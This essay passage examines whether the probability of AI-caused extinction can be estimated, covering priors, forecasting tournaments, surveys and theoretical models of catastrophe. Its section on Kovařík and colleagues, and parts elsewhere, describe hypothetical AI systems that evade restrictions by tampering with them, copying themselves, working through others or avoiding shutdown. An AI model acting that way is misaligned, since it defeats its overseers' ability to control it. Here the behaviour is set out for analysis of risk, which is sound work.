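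His position seems stronger for volcanoes and asteroids, but neither side's answer would help much with the argument about AI. Millions of years without a fatal asteroid are evidence only about asteroids, and humanity has had technologies that could kill a large part of the world's population only since the middle of the twentieth century. If such technologies had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, we would have had about a 45% chance of surviving eighty years, so our survival doesn't rule out a danger of that size.

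The same effect limits what the list of failed prophecies can show, because no historian could have added a fulfilled prophecy of human extinction to it. On Thomas's reasoning, the failures are still some evidence against such prophecies, because we would probably not be here if many of them had been sound. That evidence is strongest against the kinds of danger that had a real chance to occur, and superintelligence has not yet had that chance.

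### Counting possible futures

In the second reconstruction of Cowen's argument, extinction is one of a hundred possible scenarios and therefore has a 1% probability. Alexander replies that the scenarios need not be equally specific or equally likely, using the example of an approaching alien starship.

A commuter who knows nothing about the trains could make the same mistake. She might list four possibilities: the train is on time, or it is late because of a signal fault, a strike or bad weather. If she gives each an equal share, she puts the chance of a late train at 75%. If she instead lists a late train and three kinds of on-time train (with free seats, with standing room only, and completely full), her estimate falls to 25%, although she has learned nothing more about the railway.

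Pessimists can also argue from our inability to foresee the outcome. One of Cowen's critics argues that most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, would leave no room for anything we value, so anyone who is truly agnostic should expect the worst. Like the count of a chatbot's possible goals, this argument leaves out how strongly training favours some minds over others.

Alexander advises giving a probability of 50% to a yes-or-no question we know nothing about, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", where "bloxors" and "greeblic" are nonsense words. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to prefer one.

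The problem with counting possibilities returns once the statements being counted have a meaning. If you know nothing about the colour of a neighbour's new car, the rule gives a 50% chance that it is red. It also gives 50% to blue and 50% to green, which already adds up to 150%. Someone would also reach 150% by giving 50% each to AI causing human extinction by 2050, causing it between 2050 and 2100, and never causing it.

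Measurements cause the same problem. Philosophers often use the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally probable, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. But a 1-centimetre cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the largest has a volume of 8. If every *volume* is equally probable, only one cube in eight is that small. Someone who knows nothing about the cubes' size could justify either answer.

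Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone with a figure other than 50% needs a specific case, not to set his own estimate of 33%. He is right about that, but 50% needs a case as well, because complete ignorance doesn't make catastrophe either improbable or an even bet.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often confuse. With risk, we can work out the probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. In one of his examples, a champagne producer who knows how many bottles usually burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, such as when someone decides whether to start an unusual business, there are too few similar cases to estimate the probabilities from. By this standard, the outcome of building a superintelligence is uncertain.

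Some statisticians reply that the distinction makes no difference to a decision, because whatever we do, we act as if the danger had some probability. Cowen names no figure, but he wants to go ahead, which makes sense only if he thinks the chance of catastrophe is low enough for the benefits to be worth it.

Even so, two people can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in a mixture you don't know. You might put the chance of drawing red at 50% for either urn. Suppose you then draw a red ball from each and put it back. The chance of drawing red again is still 50% for the first urn, but it rises to 67% for the second if you began by treating every mixture as equally probable.

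Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, and it is reasonable to want to know which kind of 50% one faces. A P(doom) of 10% that comes mostly from ignorance resembles the second urn. Someone who holds that estimate should expect to revise it a good deal when evidence arrives, and has a strong reason to look for evidence before making an irreversible choice.

### Caution without a probability

Irreversibility can justify waiting even when the probability of harm is low and vague. Suppose a town wants to dam a valley that may hold the last population of a rare fish. The dam is worth 10 if the fish isn't there. If the fish is there, the dam does irreversible damage worth 100. If the town must build now or never, it should build as long as p, the chance that the fish is there, is below about 9%. At that probability, the expected gain, 10 × (1 − p), equals the expected loss, 100 × p.

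Suppose the town can instead wait a year, at a loss of 1, while biologists survey the valley to find out for certain whether it is empty, and then build only if it is. Waiting has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 1, while building at once has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, so waiting is better whenever p is above 1%. A mayor who can say only that p is between 2% and 20% therefore knows enough to order the survey, even though she can't tell whether the dam would be worth building without one.

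This is a good argument for caution under uncertainty, but it has two conditions. First, the probability has to be above some level, though nobody has to say exactly where it lies. Second, we have to learn something from the delay. If the biologists can't search the valley, the town pays for the wait and faces the same choice a year later. A pause in building AI would be worth more if researchers could use it to learn how training shapes a system's aims, and worth less if, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, researchers can't run the most important tests on weaker systems. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

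Some people want a rule that uses no probabilities. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building advanced AI is human extinction. But humans could also go extinct without it, for example in an engineered pandemic that a powerful AI system would have stopped. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so the rule gives no answer. Cowen's point about standing still matters most here, because choosing between the options requires judging which is more likely to end in extinction.

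Critics of caution often compare it to *Pascal's wager*. Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as if God exists, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs what we give up. A similar calculation works with very large finite numbers. If 10^16 people could live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all amounts to an expected loss of ten million lives. Anyone who could make up a catastrophe with that probability could then demand enormous sacrifices to prevent it.

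The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing as a bet. Tiny probabilities of catastrophe raise the same problem, because stopping AI also has some tiny chance of leading to extinction. Nobody can tell whether that chance is one in a billion or two in a billion, though the result of the calculation would depend on the difference.

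The comparison to Pascal does not apply to people who think the danger is substantial. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, and Alexander's figure was higher. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are much less likely than that.

Anyone who says that the probability of catastrophe is completely unknown, but that the stakes are so high we must stop developing advanced AI, is relying on the size of the loss alone. They still need some reason to think that the probability isn't negligible. That reason could be a base rate or evidence about a step on the way to catastrophe, such as engineers repeatedly failing to give AI systems the aims they intended.

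## Can a probability of catastrophe be right or wrong?

Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe, and many who doubt it, estimate its probability, often called P(doom). Their estimates range from 0% to more than 99%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay against the use of P(doom), compares this to a roomful of cardiologists who study the same scans and put a patient's risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. We would doubt that all of them were competent. We could find out who was wrong by following many such patients, but nobody can check estimates of P(doom) against many similar cases.

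### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can be a *frequency*, meaning how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure.

A probability can also be a *degree of belief*: how confident someone is, given what they know. A woman who thinks a meeting has a 50% chance of wasting her time probably didn't get that number by counting past meetings. The main rule is that degrees of belief must be consistent. If she gives rain a probability of 30% and dry weather 80%, she should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 80 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She would then spend $1.10 and get back $1, whatever the weather.

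Every P(doom) is a degree of belief, because nobody has observed many worlds building superintelligence and counted how many ended in catastrophe. Television viewers who hear that a famous scientist puts the risk at 20% may well think he measured it. Consistency alone isn't enough to choose between figures, because someone who says 1% and someone who says 99% can both be consistent.

Degrees of belief can still have good or bad support. A doctor who is 80% sure that a patient has appendicitis has a belief about one person, but evidence from thousands of earlier patients supports it.

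### Three ways to support a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI. They object to governments using such forecasts to make policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and can't give one if the forecaster has none. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise.

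*Induction* means estimating a risk from past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but that this is accurate enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

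*Deduction* derives a risk from a reliable model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and he assumes that he can predict everything else the man will do, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds the jewel. Asteroid risk is the nearest real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has such a model for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it to the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would keep control of it.

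A *subjective* estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, offered without a method. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave in a large forecasting tournament and found mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters' hunches deserve no more trust than anybody else's.

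Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a figure such as 3% as a measurement, but their argument supports their policy advice less well. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader replied that this is also a confident claim about something they say nobody can estimate. They list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the danger, such as that people already worried about it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low.

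### Can the world correct it?

The Cosmos Institute essay judges whether a probability is useful by "whether the world can correct it." If Graunt had doubled his figure for child deaths, the parish registers would have shown the mistake. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that COVID-19 killed 10% of those infected when the true figure was 1%, hospital data would have shown that too. But a P(doom) of 30% is consistent with either outcome, since it allows a 70% chance that AI goes well and a 30% chance that everyone dies.

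The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, since neither a wet day nor a dry one contradicts it. We can check a weather forecaster because she makes hundreds of forecasts, and it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called *calibration*. A probability for a single event can therefore be checked as part of a series of similar forecasts, but P(doom) has no such series.

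Defenders reply that we can check the forecaster on other questions. If events that someone gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, we have some reason to trust their 17% on a new question. The Cosmos Institute essay answers that forecasters build such records on questions with short deadlines, similar past cases and quick feedback, and that P(doom) has none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if an expert on elections suddenly announced that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections wouldn't persuade anyone.

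Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take at least a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking the two correctly.

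That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters in their example differ only on rare events, which make up one event in a hundred. Researchers could instead ask only about rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated disasters should expect about five of them to happen. If 1% were correct, the probability that none would happen is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. Researchers could therefore learn who exaggerates rare dangers in general, but whether the same person also exaggerates the danger from AI would still be a matter of judgement.

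Another reply to the critics is that people who refuse to give a probability still make decisions that imply one. Suppose a measure costing $1 billion would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and a finance ministry values the loss at $100 trillion. If the ministry refuses to pay, it is acting as if the probability of catastrophe were below 1 in 50,000, because above that level the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

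The Cosmos Institute essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap and reversible measures, and decide in advance which observed harms would make them do more. These are sensible policies, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on them. The ministry's calculation shows what that choice assumes, but not whether the assumption is correct.

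The essay also overstates how isolated P(doom) is from evidence. It recommends studying claims that experiments can refute, such as whether AI models that pass safety tests behave differently once conditions change. Someone whose theory of catastrophe makes one result more likely than the other must change their P(doom) once the result is known. But the essay is right that no tested model connects such results to the probability of extinction, so two people may disagree about how much to change it.

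### A score that only survivors keep

Forecasting competitions often use the *Brier score*, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Jonas gives a 50% probability to AI causing human extinction by the end of 2100, and Kira gives it 1%.

| Outcome | Jonas (50%) | Kira (1%) | Who records the score |
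|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.25 | 0.0001 | people in 2101 |
| AI kills everyone | 0.25 | 0.98 | nobody |

Over many ordinary questions, forecasters get the best average Brier score by stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe were 50%, and imagine 100 worlds like ours, with AI killing everyone in about 50 of them. Jonas, who forecast 50%, would average 0.25 across all 100 worlds, which is better than the 0.49 or so that Kira would average with her forecast of 1%, since lower Brier scores are better. But in every world where people survived to check the scores, Kira's would be far better than Jonas's. Because scores can be recorded only in those worlds, the lower forecast always gets the better recorded score, and a forecast of 0% gets the best possible one.

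Survival would still be evidence for Kira's view. It was 99% likely on her view and 50% likely on his, a likelihood ratio of about 2. A bystander who had trusted them equally should therefore go from 50% to about 66% confidence in Kira's view. That is a modest change, even though her recorded score would be 2,500 times better than his.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive, to overstate the risk. Some competitions use the *logarithmic score*, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gave 0% to an event that then happens. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure how likely a rare danger is will therefore report a figure near the top of their range. But if the event is human extinction, this penalty is as harmless as Kira's 0.98, since nobody would be left to impose it.

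One reason to ask forecasters not only about extinction but also about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity is that survivors could record them.

### Bets and markets

Betting prices would not reveal how likely traders thought human extinction was, although people who doubt a forecast often ask the forecaster to bet on it. Suppose an exchange sold a ticket that paid $100 in 2101 if AI had killed everyone. The ticket would be worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. A ticket that paid $100 if humanity survived would be worth about as much as an ordinary bond that paid $100 on the same date, since the bond also pays out only if there are people left.

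Pessimists can avoid this problem by taking the money first. Suppose a sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist agrees to pay back $300 in ten years if humanity is still here. With an ordinary loan at 6% interest, she would owe about $179 after ten years. If such a loan was available to her, the bet makes sense only if she puts the chance of extinction within ten years above about 40%.

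Such a bet shows that the pessimist means what she says, but it works badly for small probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction would raise the fair repayment only from $179 to about $181, and the lender's doubts about getting the money back would matter far more. The bet also has the same fault as the Brier score, because the only result anyone could record is that the pessimist lost.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

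In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Their method is to recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person's best strategy is to look for it too. In *Mantic Monday 11/15* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the most accurate answer as the natural point for such forecasters to converge on.

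When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, more than one answer can be stable. Karger and colleagues describe three people who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three agree. Any of these answers is stable once everyone expects it. But if at least one of them always does the serious work and the others know this, 500 million is the only stable answer.

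Karger and colleagues also discuss ways the method could fail. Friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance. A forecaster might leave out important information because the other team probably doesn't have it. They suggest using large teams to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

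They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. One group was promised prizes for the best Brier scores. A second group could win prizes for matching a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. A third group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the group predicting the superforecasters, and −0.34 for the group with no reward. On a second measure, which also covered how wide a range of outcomes people expected, the Brier group did slightly better than the group predicting the superforecasters.

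The experiment shows that rewarding forecasters for predicting experts' forecasts can be nearly as good an incentive as rewarding them for predicting events, at least when the experts have learned to be accurate from the outcomes of earlier forecasts. All ten questions had answers within four weeks, and superforecasters have had long practice on questions of that kind, but nobody has had practice forecasting extinction. If all the forecasters shared a mistaken assumption about AI, they could predict each other perfectly and all be wrong.

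Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI because there is so little evidence to find. They also expect published results to anchor later forecasts. A forecaster who wants to match her colleagues can start from the median of the last tournament, so later forecasts may agree more closely even if no one has learned anything.

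### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuading others.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100. The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

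| AI causes, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| human extinction, according to the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | 0.24% |

People who were better at predicting other participants' answers thus tended to give lower risks. If this skill is correlated with accuracy about the distant future, the lower figures deserve more weight. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know how their friends think. The last row is also based on only 16 superforecasters and five experts.

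After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AI that could replace human workers arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Both groups' original estimates were therefore low partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive by 2070. With that doubt removed, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

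By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

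This counts in the experts' favour, but mainly on how fast AI would improve and less on whether very capable AI would kill people. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought the future was. The short-term questions have not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, as people had hoped they would.

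### Looking for a question that would change minds

Few participants changed their views during the tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute set up a closer study in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study. An *adversarial collaboration* is a joint project by people who disagree. The institute recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, talked and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100.

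The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the worried group's 20%.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their view. The worried group said they would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. But the institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one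 percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried group were about research on giving AI systems the intended aims, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An answer that changed one group's view might therefore not change the other's. Questions about the economy, which make up much of the public debate about AI, mattered little to either group.

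The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

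These dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each side had in effect chosen its reference class before considering any evidence about present AI systems.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a study that recruits people because they disagree will find that they disagree. The objection is correct, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. One of the sceptics wrote in the same discussion that their group considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% "frighteningly high". People whose estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred may therefore still agree that the danger deserves more attention.

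### Surveys and the 2026 panel

Surveys include many more people but require much less from each. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not yet released the results.

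Grace and colleagues also show how much wording can change a forecast. Their respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, it could also move a P(doom) by several percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the people who choose to answer may not be typical of AI researchers.

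The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a standing panel of experts and superforecasters to make forecasts that assume a particular pace of AI progress. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

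To combine these into a single probability, we need to know how likely each pace is. *Introducing LEAP* reports an earlier survey of the panel in which experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is also between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is about 4% to 8%. This is only a rough combination of answers from different surveys, but it shows which assumptions the total depends on.

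The institute also asked the 2026 panel whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035. People will be around to score these forecasts, but the two groups' answers are so close that the result will be weak evidence of which group is better. It would also be weak evidence about superintelligence, since forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in systems such as power grids.

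## Can models and written arguments stand in for a test?

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The most direct test would be to build a superintelligence and see what happens. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that nobody should run this test unless they are already confident that AI will not cause extinction. This rules out the test for the people who most need its result. Less direct experiments have a milder form of the same problem because they typically also require building powerful AI, which adds to any danger.

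Kovařík and colleagues therefore turn to theory. A theoretical model is a simplified description of a situation, precise enough for people to work out what follows from it. Without building a bridge, an engineer can use such a model to predict that it would fall.

### Alice's rocket

Kovařík and colleagues use a story about a rocket to explain what such a model needs. Alice has built the rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob expects it to miss because he thinks it is pointed straight at the Moon and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. They agree to settle the argument with a model, but if nobody in their world has invented calculus, they can't predict the flight accurately.

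They can still look for a model good enough to check Bob's argument. It has to include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the time the rocket takes to reach the place where the Moon was. In a model with a stationary Moon, the rocket would land, but that wouldn't answer Bob's argument, because the model leaves out the motion he is worried about.

A model can meet all these conditions and still mislead. If it represents the Moon as a single point, a rocket that arrives a few hundred kilometres from the centre will count as a miss, even though it would hit the surface. Whoever builds the model must also try to make it realistic, and can't just make up a speed for the Moon. Even a good model would only show whether Bob's argument is right. If he is wrong about the Moon, the rocket could still fail for another reason, such as exploding on the launch pad.

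### Goodhart's law taken to the extreme

Kovařík and colleagues want to model a version of *Goodhart's law*, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish, some will hang up on customers with difficult problems. The version they want to model, *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might write down for an AI system would lead to human extinction if the system pursued it to the extreme. Kovařík and colleagues take no position on whether it is true.

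They call this the weak version because it concerns only what happens in the limit. It doesn't specify how hard an AI system must pursue a goal before people die, or whether any real system could pursue one that hard. Someone who considers AI safe in practice could therefore accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that a superintelligence built by present methods would pursue its goals hard enough to kill us.

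The argument for the law has four steps. Each step requires something of any model that could check it.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. | These ideas must depend on the details of the modelled world. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" is no use. |
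| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. | The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything. |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. | Some outcomes must represent human extinction. |
| Restrictions will not hold back a sufficiently powerful AI, because the world offers many ways round them. | At least one way round must exist: the AI can work through others, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or exploit something its designers didn't know. |

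Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a hypothetical robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could rub out the chalk, or build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside.

Most computer games and simulations fail at least one condition. A boat-racing game, for example, has nothing in it that represents the end of humanity. A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft could meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. The real world meets all four, but nobody can calculate what an AI would do in it.

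### Too simple to inform, too complex to solve

A simple model shows why the conditions matter. An AI system manages 100 hectares of land, and its makers tell it to grow as much wheat as possible. People also need woodland to survive, but the makers forget to mention it. The system's best plan is to plough all 100 hectares, which kills everyone. If the makers require 20 hectares to remain woodland, the best plan is to plough the other 80, and people survive.

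Anyone can check both answers, but neither tells us much about AI. The first disaster happens because the modeller made people depend on woodland and then left woodland out of the goal. The rule works in the second case because the system can only choose how much land to plough. A more informative model would let the system look for ways around the rule, but would be harder to solve.

Kovařík and colleagues say that a rigorous theoretical argument needs a model that experts can solve. For each goal of interest, an outstanding team should be able to find a nearly perfect strategy for the AI and prove that it is one. Some versions of poker meet this standard, but a simulation of the world based on Newtonian physics would not. Each of the four conditions seems to make a model more complex, so a model that met them all might be far too complex to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly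 powerful AI. They conclude that human extinction caused by AI "might be a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods."

The conclusion is tentative. Kovařík and colleagues have not proved that every informative model is too hard to solve, and they derived their conditions from one argument, though they expect similar arguments to yield similar ones. Researchers might also split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. If Kovařík and colleagues are right, sceptics can't use such models to disprove the law either.

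Their standard for a solvable model may also be stricter than necessary, because mathematicians can sometimes prove something about the best strategy without finding it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. John Nash proved that the first player can always win with perfect play, but nobody knows the winning moves on large boards. Someone might similarly prove that nearly every goal leads to extinction without working out how, but the proof would still have to apply to a model that meets the four conditions.

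### Cowen asks for a model

On the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, Tyler Cowen argued that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case (Cowen, 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* includes part of the conversation, in which Cowen says he asked many well-informed people whether there was "any actual mathematical model of this process" by which the world is supposed to end. He had found none, although AI risk had been seriously discussed for some twenty years. COVID-19 and climate change, he says, have many models, which everyone can examine and test against data even if they dislike them. A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023) makes a related complaint, that the pessimists' arguments lack the large body of peer-reviewed research behind warnings about climate change.

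Cowen is asking for both a model and data to test it, and the model is much easier to supply. One person who took up his challenge wrote a small program in which AI systems become better aligned for a while, then rapidly become less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. By this person's account, Cowen thought the program was cool but not actual evidence. Cowen seems right, because the drop in alignment follows from the programmer's assumptions, and no data showed whether those assumptions were true.

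Models of epidemics also leave out a great deal. In the simplest kind, each infected person infects two others, so 100 cases become 200, then 400. Real people differ in how many others they meet, and some stay at home when they feel ill. The model can still be useful, because within weeks researchers can count cases and see whether those omissions matter. There is no such count for superintelligence. A formal model without data is an argument written in symbols. The symbols can still help, because people have to state their assumptions to use them and can find contradictions more easily.

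One reply to Cowen is that his demand for a tested model would have ruled out a real danger in the past. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built such a model to show that the descendants of African apes would threaten the descendants of American ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed an ape, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Ground sloths are now extinct, probably in large part because humans hunted them.

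The example shows that a danger can be real even when nobody can model it. But we single out the apes only because we know what happened to them. An observer at the time could have told an equally plausible story about thousands of other species, and nearly all of them would have been wrong.

### Putting numbers on survival

Cappelen and colleagues offer a less ambitious alternative to a formal model, setting out the case for catastrophe as an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, one of the premises must be false. A scientific dead end or a ban would make the first false, and the second would be false if the systems had harmless goals or we could oversee them reliably.

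Cappelen and colleagues call these four possibilities *survival stories* and see a difficulty in each:

- A scientific dead end is hard to expect when AI keeps improving and attracts so much money and talent.
- A ban would need the whole world's agreement, although each country would gain by continuing.
- AI systems may compete with people for resources, and may resist people's attempts to control them.
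- The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safeguards must be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Sceptics often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues reply that stories of survival may be just as speculative, and that optimists should say which survival story they believe.

The four stories also provide a way to estimate P(doom). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so:

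P(doom) = P(no dead end) × P(no ban) × P(no harmless goals) × P(no reliable oversight)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' examples, a dead end has a 10% chance, a ban 20%, harmless goals 50% and reliable oversight 40%. P(doom) is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The table shows how P(doom) changes if we change only the chance of harmless goals.

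| Chance of harmless goals | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 4.3% |

One disputed number can therefore move the result by a factor of nine. The differences grow if people disagree about all four. Someone who gives every story a 10% chance gets a P(doom) of about 66%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, which is 6,561 times lower. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. In fact the optimist considers it only about three times more likely.)

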